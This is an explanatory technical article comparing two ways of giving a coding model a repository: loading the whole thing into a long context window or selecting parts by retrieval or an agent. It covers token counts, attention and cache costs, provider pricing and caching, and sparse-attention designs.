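# Reading a whole code repository in a long context window, or selecting the relevant parts

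## Repositories measured in tokens, and the ways to give one to a model

A code repository contains a software project's source code, tests, configuration and documentation. Large language models now fix bugs and add features in these projects, but to do so they must have the relevant code in their input. A programmer can include the whole repository, if it fits, or use a search to select only the relevant parts.

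For a long time, a model could read a whole repository only if the project was tiny. Most models accepted about 8,000 tokens, and later 32,000 or 128,000, according to Google's *Long context*, a developers' guide written for the Gemini 1.5 models of 2024, which were the first to accept a million. In December 2026, a million is usual for a leading general model, and a few specialised models accept several million, so for many projects developers can now either give a model the whole repository or select the relevant parts.

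A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It may be a single character or a whole word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters for Gemini models. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. The model does not receive code outside the window, though it may retain some of it from training if the project is public.

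### One bug report by both routes

In an invented example, a Python library for business reports has 60,000 lines of code. A user complains that exporting a table as a CSV file loses the last row whenever the table has exactly 1,000 rows. The fault is in a small helper function in another folder, which splits long tables into pages and stops one row early when the last page is exactly full. The export code is correct, and neither "CSV" nor "export" appears in the helper's file.

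A short script can give the model the whole repository by joining all the files into one long text, with each file's path above its contents, and adding the bug report and a request for a patch (a list of lines to remove and add). At 11 tokens a line, a ratio explained below, the input comes to 660,000 tokens. The model answers in one call without tools, an approach researchers describe as single-shot. The input is certain to contain the faulty helper, but the model still has to find it among 60,000 lines. Some of those lines are distractors, meaning text that resembles what the model needs but is irrelevant to the bug, such as the code that exports to Excel.

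To search first, the programmer adds a selection step, any stage that decides which parts of the repository the model will read. In retrieval, a common kind of selection, a program cuts the code into pieces, ranks them against a query (here the text of the bug report) and gives the model the top-ranked ones. Ten pieces of 60 lines each make 6,600 tokens, a hundredth of the repository. But a ranking by shared words will favour the CSV exporter, its tests and its documentation over the helper, which shares no distinctive words with the report. Recall is the share of the needed code that the step selected. If a good fix requires seeing one piece of the exporter and one piece containing the helper, and only the exporter piece was selected, recall is one half. Precision is the share of the selected code that was needed, here one piece in ten. A model that sees only those ten pieces may well patch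 the exporter, even though the fault isn't there.

The model can also search while it works. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. The scaffold, which Anthropic also calls a harness, is the program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and manages its input. In the CSV case, the agent searches for "csv", opens the exporter, sees that it calls the paging helper, searches for the helper's name, opens that file, corrects the condition and runs the tests. It may have read 2,000 lines out of 60,000, and it found the helper by following a function call that no word-based ranking would have caught. Scaffolds range from elaborate to minimal. Anthropic reports that its earlier Claude models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even with extra helper tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished it using only the screen images.

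Subquadratic, which sells a model with a very long window, argues in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) that retrieving, summarising or discarding text can lose information before it is clear whether the model needs it. This objection closely fits the invented bug. The company grants that looping over the text often produces better answers, but says that this takes many slow, expensive iterations and can still miss something. Google's 2024 guide similarly advised developers to start by putting everything into the window, but also told them to leave out tokens the model does not need. For a repository, these two pieces of advice conflict, because nobody knows which files a bug involves until someone has looked for it.

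### Window sizes in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has a context window of 1 million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one answer, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. The three cheaper models in the current Claude line have the same limits.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input and up to 128,000 output, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry that draws on OpenAI's model pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same three numbers for the model's predecessor. The input limit is the window minus the maximum output, so a repository loaded whole has to fit within 922,000 tokens.

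Google (2026) made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October. In *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews that input, thinking and output share the model's window of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe the same arrangement for the sibling models Neon and Hydrogen, and specify that "output" includes thinking, tool calls and the final response.

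A few specialised models take longer inputs by using attention methods that process only part of the input. SubQ Savant, which Subquadratic released on 2 December 2026, takes 4 million tokens. Mirendil's Fern 0.1, still in early access, takes 10 million. So does Protea, which the start-up Refiant launched in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026).

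For the general models, these limits apply when developers call the model from their own programs. Chat applications can offer less. In the Claude app, Fable 5 has 500,000 tokens and models outside a listed group have 200,000, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) collects complaints that the Gemini app loses track of a conversation long before the advertised million tokens. One user guessed that the real limit was near 16,000 tokens, and Google had not yet replied. Others found the full window in Google's AI Studio, a tool for developers.

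A model's context window is the maximum input it will accept. Its effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs a given task well. This length depends on the task and can be much shorter than the window. SiliconANGLE puts it at no more than a few hundred thousand tokens for most leading models.

### From lines of code to tokens

Programmers measure repositories in lines, so comparing one with a context window requires a conversion rate, and the published rates differ by a factor of three. Google tells subscribers to its consumer plans that a million tokens hold 30,000 lines of code, as Simons reports, which is about 33 tokens a line. It tells developers 50,000 lines, or 20 tokens a line. Mirendil equates Fern's 10 million tokens with half a million lines, which is also 20 tokens a line. *100M Token Context Windows*, an August 2024 announcement from the start-up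 Magic, equates 100 million tokens with about 10 million lines, or 10 tokens a line. At these rates, the 60,000-line library of the example could be anywhere from 600,000 tokens, which would fit into Claude Fable 5.2's window, to 2 million, which is twice the window's size.

The developers' figure of 20 tokens per line follows from Google's assumption of "the standard 80 characters per line", at four characters per token. But 80 characters is a customary maximum, and real code has many short lines, closing brackets and blank lines. The consumer figure of 33 tokens is harder to explain, since it would mean an average line of more than 130 characters.

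Counts of real code are much lower. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes 4,687 private repositories from companies, in 84 programming languages, with 1.034 billion lines and 45.4 billion characters. That averages 44 characters a line, or 11 tokens at four characters per token. *CIDR* counts every physical line, including blank lines and comments, which a whole-repository prompt would also include.

Two older sources give similar figures. *Jointly Learning to Repair Code and Generate Commit Message* (2021) gives the average length of buggy code samples in five languages, in tokens and lines. Dividing tokens by lines gives 7.6 tokens a line for JavaScript and C#, and about 8.6 for Python, Java and C++. A separate single-language set in the same paper comes to 13. *Power-Laws and the Conservation of Information in discrete token systems* (2012) covers 55.5 million lines of mostly open-source software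 with almost half a billion tokens, or 9 a line. Those tokens are probably counted as a compiler would count them, with a variable name as one token regardless of its length, so the figures agree less closely than they appear to.

Eleven tokens a line is therefore a fair but rough working figure. The rule of four characters a token describes text in general, and each company's models split indentation, symbols and long names differently. At three characters a token, the *CIDR* average would rise to about 15 tokens a line. Data files and machine-generated code can also have very long lines. Developers can count the tokens in a particular repository instead of estimating them. Google, for example, offers a function that counts the tokens of an input before they send it.

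### What fits

The table below gives estimated token counts for repositories of very different sizes, at 11 tokens a line and at Google's more cautious 20. The smallest is a desktop video editor written by an AI agent, which Chen Zhang describes in an essay on long-running agents. Three rows come from the size distribution in *CIDR*. The Linux figure is for version 2.6.27, from 2008, and the kernel has grown a great deal since.

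| Repository | Lines | Tokens at 11 a line | Tokens at 20 a line | Smallest window that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video editor written by an agent | 8,192 | 90,000 | 164,000 | 1 million |
| *CIDR*, median repository | 14,157 | 156,000 | 283,000 | 1 million |
| *CIDR*, 75th percentile | 67,088 | 740,000 | 1.3 million | 1 million at 11 a line, 4 million at 20 |
| *CIDR*, 90th percentile | 337,270 | 3.7 million | 6.7 million | 4 million at 11 a line, 10 million at 20 |
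| Linux 2.6.27 | 13.5 million | 149 million | 270 million | none |

At 11 tokens per line, a million tokens hold about 91,000 lines. So between three quarters and nine tenths of the repositories in *CIDR* would fit into the million-token window of a leading general model. A 4-million-token window would hold slightly more than nine tenths.

That probably overstates how widely usable the whole-repository route is. The average repository in *CIDR* has about 220,000 lines, more than fifteen times the median, so a minority of very large repositories holds most of the code. If programmers spend their time in proportion to the amount of code, much of their work happens in repositories that do not fit. The sample is also skewed, because Savenkov recruited many of the contributors from among firms that had already worked with the data company Fermatix, in fields such as web and mobile applications,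 financial technology and online shops. And a company may spread one product over many repositories, so a window that fits one of them may not fit the whole system.

The largest repositories do not fit in a context window. 杨 reports that Gemini 4 Argon helped the team behind Google's Chrome browser restructure tens of millions of lines of code, cutting months of work to weeks. Even 20 million lines would come to 220 million tokens, about two hundred times Argon's window, so the model had to read that code in parts.

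Even for small projects, the "whole repository" given to a model leaves out images and the complete history of past changes. Tools generated 18 percent of the lines in *CIDR*, and a sensible script would skip many of those too. Leaving them out is already a crude form of selection that requires no knowledge of the bug.

### What else fills the window

The code has to share the window with the instructions, tool descriptions, tool output, and the model's reasoning and answer. If a programmer loads the 75th-percentile repository into Claude Fable 5.2, the code takes 740,000 tokens. Setting aside 128,000 for the longest answer leaves 132,000 for everything else.

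That is ample for a single-shot call, but an agent can use it up quickly. Zhang estimates that on a long task a 128,000-token window forces compression about every thirty minutes. Compression, which others call compaction, shortens the agent's history by summarizing or cutting it so that the agent can continue. Each round may discard something the agent needs later. At Zhang's pace, an agent that began with the whole repository in its window would reach its first compaction in roughly half an hour, with most of the window occupied by code it may never consult.

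An agent working on a small repository can still run out of context window, because over a long run the record of its work can outgrow the code. The video editor in the table took 1,868 tool calls over 11.5 hours. If each call and its result had used only 500 tokens, the total would have been 934,000 tokens, ten times the size of the finished program.

### SWE-bench Verified and the resolve rate

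Comparing the two routes requires a set of tasks that both can attempt. The most common is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software developers reviewed a larger benchmark called SWE-bench and removed tasks with vague reports or unfair tests. For each task, the model gets the bug report and the repository as it was before the project's programmers fixed the bug, and it must produce a patch. The evaluators apply the patch and run the project's tests. The patch succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

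The resolve rate is the share of tasks for which the patch meets that standard. A system that solves 350 of the 500 has a resolve rate of 70 percent. The rate depends on both the model and its scaffold, so the same model can score differently with a different way of finding code. It also doesn't show why a task failed. The selection step may have missed the faulty file, or the model may have had the file in its context and written a bad fix. To distinguish these cases, recall has to be measured separately, usually by checking whether the model read the files that the project's programmers changed. Because the projects are public, the model's training data may also include the code, or even the fix, which can make a weak selection step look better than it would on a company's private code.

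## What it costs to read a whole repository: attention, memory and price

For the CSV bug, the whole library came to 660,000 tokens and the ten retrieved pieces to 6,600. Reading the library takes far more than a hundred times as much computation as reading the pieces, because a model relates each token to all the tokens before it. Providers, however, charge by the token, and a developer who resends the same text within a few minutes may pay a fortieth of the usual rate for it.

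### How self-attention relates tokens

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention first mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately.

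To do the mixing, the layer multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, which yields a query, a key and a value for that token. It then scores the current token's query against the key of each token up to and including the current one. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. When the model reads the exporter's call to the paging helper, for instance, the scores may be high for the helper's definition 300,000 tokens earlier, and information about the definition then enters the vector for the call. In matrix form:

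Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. For an input of n tokens, QKᵀ is a table of scores with n rows and n columns. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax function turns each row into weights. Language models use causal attention, which discards the scores for later tokens, so it needs only about half of the table. Each layer also splits the work among several parallel heads with shorter queries and keys. The heads' widths normally add up to d, so the split doesn't change the number of operations.

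### Counting the operations

A standard layer has four d × d attention matrices, one each for queries, keys and values, and one that combines the heads' outputs. Its feed-forward network has two matrices, one that widens the vector to 4d numbers and one that narrows it back to d. That makes 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so applying these weights takes 24d² operations per token, however long the input is.

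The comparison between tokens costs extra. The token at position i needs i scores, and each score takes about 2d operations across all heads. Adding up i weighted values takes another 2d per value. The total is 4id, and because the average position in an input of n tokens is n/2, the average cost is 2nd per token. For the whole input, one layer therefore needs about

24nd² + 2n²d

operations. The second term is the quadratic cost of attention: doubling the input quadruples it. The two terms are equal when n = 12d.

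Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. With those dimensions, the two terms are equal at about 98,000 tokens. The table includes counts for inputs longer than Llama 3 accepts. Its last column assumes a steady 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022.

| Input | Attention relative to the rest | Total operations | Time on one chip |
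|---|---|---|---|
| 6,600 tokens (ten retrieved pieces) | 0.07 | 9.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.9 seconds |
| 98,000 tokens | 1 | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 25 seconds |
| 660,000 tokens (the whole library) | 6.7 | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 11 minutes |
| 1 million tokens | 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 24 minutes |
| 10 million tokens | 102 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 37 hours |

The library has a hundred times as many tokens as the retrieved pieces and needs about 720 times the arithmetic. Providers spread a long input over many chips, so a user waits much less than eleven minutes, but the provider still uses the same total chip time.

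These figures describe a plain transformer in which every layer compares all tokens and every token uses all the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the dimensions of their current models. A wider model reaches the crossover at a longer input, near 197,000 tokens for d = 16,384. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which apply only part of their feed-forward weights to each token. That shrinks the first term, so attention can dominate at a shorter input. Designs in which some layers attend to only part of the input have the opposite effect.

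### The key-value cache

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier ones. Recomputing them for the whole library at every step would be absurdly slow, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 328 kilobytes. A million tokens need 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes that the model's weights occupy. The library in the example needs 216 gigabytes, and the ten retrieved pieces need about 2.

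The model has 64 query heads, and each group of eight already shares one set of keys and values. If every query head had its own set, the million-token cache would grow to 2.6 terabytes. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the cache in either case.

The cache grows in proportion to the input, more slowly than the arithmetic does. It is still expensive for the provider because many users can share one copy of the weights, but each normally needs a separate cache. The memory that holds a single session of a million tokens could hold about 150 sessions of 6,600 tokens. The chips must also read the entire cache for each token of the answer. If together they read 10 terabytes a second, reading a 328-gigabyte cache takes 33 milliseconds, which limits a single answer to about 30 tokens a second when the model generates one token per pass.

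### FlashAttention saves memory traffic

A straightforward implementation of attention writes out the full table of scores, applies the softmax, and reads the table back to combine the values. At a million tokens, the table for one head in one layer has 10¹² entries, which take up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each. Even for short inputs, chips spend much of their time moving this table between their large, slow main memory and the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units.

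*FlashAttention* (Dao and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing the full table of scores. The program loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into fast memory, computes the scores for that block, and immediately adds the weighted values to a running total. The softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which is not available until the last block, so for each query the program also keeps the largest score so far and the sum of the exponentials so far. When a later block contains a larger score, the program rescales the running total. After the last block, it divides by the final sum. Apart from rounding, the result matches the original formula.

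Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention with the standard method on the attention computation in a training step of GPT-2 medium, a small language model. FlashAttention did more arithmetic, 75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion, because it recomputes some scores instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

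With FlashAttention, the extra memory that attention needs grows only linearly with the input. Million-token windows would hardly be practical without that saving. But the program still compares every query with every earlier key, so the number of score calculations is unchanged, and the 2n²d term and the operation counts in the table above apply to FlashAttention too.

### Lower bounds and a refuted hypothesis

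Two papers give reasons to think that no algorithm can compute the same result without comparing all the pairs. In *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm computes attention in substantially less than quadratic time, even approximately. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, Alman and Song (2023) showed that the time needed for a close approximation depends on the size of the numbers in Q, K and V. For n tokens and vectors of length proportional to log n, an algorithm can compute a very good approximation in nearly linear time as long as those numbers stay well below √(log n). Once they reach that order of magnitude, the same hypothesis implies that a close approximation takes nearly quadratic time.

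The hypothesis, SETH for short, concerns logical satisfiability, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that make a formula true. In k-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions with at most k variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and under SETH no algorithm does much better for large k. ETH is the weaker hypothesis that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted ETH with an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, which grows more slowly than any exponential. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is also false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

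Both theorems about attention have the form "if SETH holds, then attention is slow". The implications are still valid, but with SETH false they no longer show that attention is slow. However, their reductions use a simpler problem called orthogonal vectors as an intermediate step, and the bounds can be derived from a conjecture about that problem alone.

In the orthogonal vectors problem, two collections, A and B, each contain n lists of zeros and ones. The task is to determine whether some list in A and some list in B never have a 1 in the same position. The conjecture is that no algorithm can do this in n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε above zero, once the lists are somewhat longer than log n.

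A simplified construction shows why fast attention would disprove the conjecture. The lists in A serve as queries and those in B as keys, scaled so that each score is −2 ln n times the number of shared 1s. An extra key of all zeros always scores 0. It has the value 1, and all the other keys have the value 0. The output for a query is then 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the exponentials of its scores against B. If every list in B shares a 1 with the query, each exponential is at most 1/n², so S is at most 1/n and the output is almost 1. If some list shares none, S is at least 1 and the output is at most one half. A single attention computation therefore shows, for all n queries, whether any list in B shares no 1s with the query, and a much faster way to compute attention would also solve orthogonal vectors much faster.

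Keles and colleagues start their reductions from the orthogonal vectors problem. Alman and Song start from finding an approximately closest pair of points, which Rubinstein showed in 2018 to be hard if SETH holds. *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (Chen and Williams, 2019) proves that a substantially faster algorithm for either problem gives one for the other. Alman and Song's bound can therefore rest on the orthogonal vectors conjecture as well as on SETH.

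The refutation of SETH removes one of the main reasons for believing that conjecture, but does not refute it, because SETH implies the conjecture and no proof is known in the other direction. The conjecture still has some independent support. Gao and colleagues showed in 2017 that a faster algorithm for a version of the problem would lead to faster algorithms for a whole class of questions about sparse graphs.

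The new satisfiability algorithm does not give a faster attention algorithm either. The reductions convert satisfiability problems into attention problems, so fast attention would imply fast satisfiability, but not the reverse. Alman and Song's quick method for small entries never depended on the hypothesis, so it still works. All these bounds concern exact or nearly exact attention on worst-case inputs, so they never ruled out models that skip most of the comparisons.

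### What providers charge

Developers pay per million tokens, and the rate for input depends on whether the provider has recently processed the same text. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the key-value cache after a call. If the next call begins with the same text, the model reuses the cache and processes only what follows. Developers pay a "write" rate above the ordinary input price on the first call, then a much lower "read" rate for the reused text on later calls.

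| Price per million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra, up to 272,000 input tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra, above 272,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $8 | $8 | $16 |
| Cache write, shortest lifetime | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Cached read | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Output | $40 | $40 | $60 |

The Claude prices for input, output and cache reads come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The $10 price for cache writes is an inference, which assumes that they still cost 1.25 times the input price. Anthropic's price list of October 2025 used that multiplier for a five-minute cache lifetime, and charged twice the input price for an hour. Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* gives $12.50 for writes and $10 for input, the same ratio, and eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* found that only the read price changed in the next version.

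For Astra, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the lower rates, with a 30-minute lifetime for cache writes. The higher rates reflect a surcharge that TrustList reports. When a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles its input and caching prices and raises its output price by half for the whole request. An uncached prompt of exactly 272,000 tokens therefore costs $2.18, and one more token raises the bill to $4.35. OpenAI applied the same rule to the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

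Anthropic removed its own surcharge earlier in 2026. According to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a 900,000-token request to either model costs the same per token as a 9,000-token request. The calculations below assume that Fable 5.2 follows this policy. In the plain transformer of the earlier table, the longer request would need about nine times the arithmetic per token. So either the Claude models avoid much of that work, or the price of short requests helps cover the cost of long ones. Because prices can't show which explanation is right, they are poor evidence of how much computation a model uses.

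The price of reading a repository also depends on how many tokens the model divides it into. According to eesel AI, Claude models since Opus 4.7 divide the same text into roughly 30 percent more tokens than earlier Claude models did, so the same repository costs more to read even at the same price per token.

### A session of forty calls

Suppose a programmer loads a repository of 800,000 tokens and works through a task in 40 calls, with the repository first in every prompt, followed by the conversation. On Claude Fable 5.2 without caching, reading the repository costs $6.40 per call, or $256 for all 40. With caching, the first call writes the repository to the cache for $8 and the other 39 read it for 16 cents each, for a total of $14.24. On GPT-6.2 Astra, every call exceeds the surcharge threshold, and the same session costs $512 without caching and $40.96 with it.

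An agent that searches the repository starts with a nearly empty prompt. In this example, its history grows by about 2,000 tokens a call, to 80,000 at the end, and averages 40,000. The 40 calls process 1.6 million tokens in total. Without caching, that costs $12.80 on either model. With caching, the write rate applies once to each of the 80,000 new tokens, and the read rate applies to the other 1.52 million. The total is then about $1.10 on Claude and $1.41 on Astra.

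| Input cost of the session | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whole repository, 40 calls, no caching | $256.00 | $512.00 |
| Whole repository, 40 calls, cached | $14.24 | $40.96 |
| Whole repository, 40 calls, cached, with ten edits halfway through the text | $53.44 | $117.76 |
| Whole repository, one call, no caching | $6.40 | $12.80 |
| Agent averaging 40,000 tokens, 40 calls, no caching | $12.80 | $12.80 |
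| Agent averaging 40,000 tokens, 40 calls, cached | $1.10 | $1.41 |

The figures exclude output, and those for the whole-repository route also exclude the conversation after the code. Both would add little here. If each call produces 1,000 tokens, output adds $1.60 on Claude. On Astra, it adds $1.60 for the agent, or $2.40 at the surcharged rate.

Caching cuts the cost of the whole-repository session by 94 percent on Claude and 92 percent on Astra, but the cached agent is still 13 and 29 times cheaper, respectively. A single uncached reading of the repository on Claude costs as much as about 230 of the agent's calls, or about 130 if each call also writes 500 tokens of output. This comparison assumes that compaction keeps the agent's history near the same average length. An agent that searches aimlessly for many hundreds of calls would lose its price advantage.

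Reading the whole repository becomes cheaper than searching it when many short questions concern the same code. Once the repository is in Claude's cache, each additional single-shot question costs 16 cents for input, compared with $1.10 for a 40-call search. A team that asks 200 questions about an unchanging snapshot would pay $39.84, or about 20 cents a question, if the cache never expires between questions. This is a saving only if the answers are as good as the search agent's.

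Cheaper cached reads have made reading the whole repository more competitive during 2026. The cached session would have cost $41.20 at Fable 5's prices, with reads at $1 per million tokens. It would have cost $82.40, twice the present figure, at the long-context rates OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra at every standard rate, so the cached session costs $10.24 on Sol if the same surcharge applies.

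According to TrustList, OpenAI charges half price for batch requests, 30 percent less for requests that may take up to two hours, and 40 percent less for those that may take up to eight. These discounts help only with isolated calls, such as reading the whole repository in a single request. In a 40-call session, each call depends on the result of the one before, so the delays would add up.

### When the cache expires or the code changes

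Sending a cached prompt N times costs w + (N − 1)r times the ordinary price of sending it once, where w is the price multiplier for writing to the cache and r is the multiplier for reading from it. In OpenAI's example, w is 1.25 and r is 0.1, so ten requests cost 2.15 times the ordinary price of one instead of ten times. For GPT-6.2 Astra r is 0.05, and for Claude Fable 5.2 it is 0.025. Caching therefore saves money from the second call on, as long as that call comes before the cache expires.

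On Astra, the cache lasts at least 30 minutes after each read, but it can lapse during a longer test run or a lunch break. The next call then writes all 800,000 tokens again, for $16 instead of 64 cents. Since 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), developers can pay for a 12-hour lifetime instead. The first write then costs 2.5 times the input price, or $32, which is $16 more than the short-lifetime write. That extra is slightly more than the cost of one lapse, so the longer lifetime saves money only if it prevents at least two. On Claude, a write with a one-hour lifetime costs twice the input price, which adds $4.80. A lapse there costs $7.84, so preventing one is enough to save money.

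Edits are a worse problem, because the purpose of most sessions is to change the code. The provider can reuse the stored keys and values only up to the first difference between the old prompt and the new one, because from the second layer on, a token's key and value also contain information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens. If the programmer corrects the paging helper and rebuilds the prompt, the model has to process every file after the helper again, even if those files haven't changed.

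If the edited file is 100,000 tokens into the prompt, the remaining 700,000 tokens lose their cache, and the next call on Claude costs $7.02 instead of $0.16. If ten edits fall halfway through the repository on average, as assumed in the table, they account for about three quarters of the bill on Claude.

Even the text before an edit can be reused only if the provider has saved a prefix that ends before the edit. OpenAI saves prefixes at markers called breakpoints, up to four per request, and looks for matches only at breakpoints or at the ends of certain messages. If a script sends the repository as one block with a single breakpoint at the end, none of the cache can be reused when the last file changes. With breakpoints at 200,000, 400,000, 600,000 and 800,000 tokens, the first 400,000 tokens would still be reusable after an edit at 500,000.

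OpenAI advises adding new messages at the end and leaving earlier text unchanged. For a repository, that means keeping the outdated file where it is and appending the patch. This preserves the cache, but the prompt then contains both the old version of the function and the patch, which the model has to combine. A script could also put the files most likely to change last, though somebody has to predict which ones the task will change. An agent that opens files one at a time follows OpenAI's advice automatically, because each time it reads a file, the contents are added to the end of its history.

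Smaller changes can break the match too. OpenAI warns against putting timestamps or user-specific text near the beginning, and against changing the order of tool definitions. According to OpenAI, the first call after compaction may reuse less of the cache because compaction replaces the earlier conversation, although the shorter input can still make that call cheaper overall. In a whole-repository prompt, the code comes before the conversation, and the cached code can still be reused after compaction if a marker separates it from the conversation.

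Caching also has limits. Cached tokens still count towards OpenAI's limit on tokens per minute, so an 800,000-token prompt uses 800,000 tokens of a team's allowance each time the team sends it. The stored states sit on individual machines, and above about 15 requests a minute, OpenAI may send some requests to machines that lack the cache. Each newly generated token must still attend to the whole repository, even when the repository is cached.

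### Why Codex uses about a quarter of its model's window

In July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model with a window of 1.05 million tokens. *The Context Window Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex limited the window by default to a nominal 372,000 tokens until 13 July and 272,000 afterwards. Codex keeps 5 percent of that in reserve, so the usable window fell from 353,400 to 258,400 tokens, without advance notice. At 11 tokens a line, 258,400 tokens is about 23,500 lines. The median company repository in Savenkov's sample would fit with about 100,000 tokens to spare, but the one at the 75th percentile would not.

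An OpenAI engineer who posts on X as Tibo said OpenAI made the reduction because the larger setting had used up subscribers' allowances faster than intended. In August he announced that subscribers could switch on the full window themselves. Until then, they had needed an API key, which is used to pay by the token. *Codex 中 GPT-5.6 Sol 百万上下文放开* (杨, 2026) reported that he described the default as a compromise between performance and cost. Some who switched said that one intensive session could use much of a week's allowance.

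The new nominal window of 272,000 tokens also matches the price threshold, so no request exceeds the length above which OpenAI doubles the input price. Trilogy AI warns about this surcharge in its guide to enabling the larger window. But the surcharge cannot fully explain the limit for subscribers, because OpenAI exempts people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account from extra long-context charges. They still use up their allowance faster with long contexts, because each call processes more tokens.

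Vaughan argues that the cap makes summaries more reliable. With 272,000 tokens, compaction happens roughly once in a deep investigation and has a manageable amount to summarise. With a million, he argues, so much history would build up before the first compaction that the summary would be unreliable. Users who asked OpenAI to restore the larger window complained that compacting sooner had caused the agent to lose requirements and details. Both can be right, because a larger window requires fewer summaries, but each one has to condense more history.

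*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced OpenAI's first model trained to continue a task across several windows through compaction, over millions of tokens in total. Compaction can still save a lot of money at current prices. On GPT-6.2 Astra, a call that reads 250,000 tokens from the cache costs 10 cents, and one that reads 900,000 costs 72 cents.

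## Attention that reads only part of the input

Most of the comparisons that make attention quadratic barely affect the result, because the softmax gives most earlier tokens weights close to zero. Newer models skip most of these comparisons. The method for selecting which ones to skip determines whether a model can still connect the exporter's call with the paging helper's definition 300,000 tokens earlier.

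### Sliding windows

In a layer with a sliding window, each token attends only to the w tokens before it. Reading n tokens takes about nw comparisons per layer instead of n²/2, and the layer keeps keys and values only for the last w tokens. If w is 4,096, a million-token input needs about 4 billion comparisons per layer instead of 500 billion.

Information can travel further than w, because a token passes on what it has gathered from its own window to later tokens in the next layer. Forty such layers could in theory relay information across 164,000 tokens, which is still too short to reach the helper in the CSV bug. The real reach is much shorter, according to research cited in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on an open-weight model with a million-token window. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues write in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, on an earlier Subquadratic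 model, that attention with fixed patterns has failed on long-context retrieval tests. V4.1-Flash uses sliding windows in every layer, but all except the first two layers also have a second mechanism that can reach the whole input.

### A cheap scorer that picks k tokens

That second mechanism descends from DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or DSA, which the company described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Each layer has a small extra component, the "lightning indexer", that scores all earlier tokens for relevance to the current one. The layer then runs ordinary attention on the k tokens with the highest scores, where k is 2,048. For the current token t and an earlier token s, the score is

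I(t, s) = Σⱼ gⱼ(t) · ReLU(qⱼ(t) · u(s))

The scorer has several heads, numbered j. Each head computes a short query qⱼ(t) from the current token and multiplies it with u(s), a short key that all the heads share. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and gⱼ(t) weights each head for the current token. When the model reads the exporter's call to the helper, a good scorer gives the helper's definition a high score, so the definition gets one of the 2,048 places however far back it is.

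DeepSeek added DSA to a model it had already trained with full attention. It first froze the model and trained only the scorer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to reproduce the distribution of the full attention weights. It then turned on selection and trained everything together on another 944 billion tokens. The converted model performed about as well as its predecessor on short and long tasks, and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. DeepSeek also reports a significant speed-up on long inputs, which it estimated from benchmarks of its deployed service.

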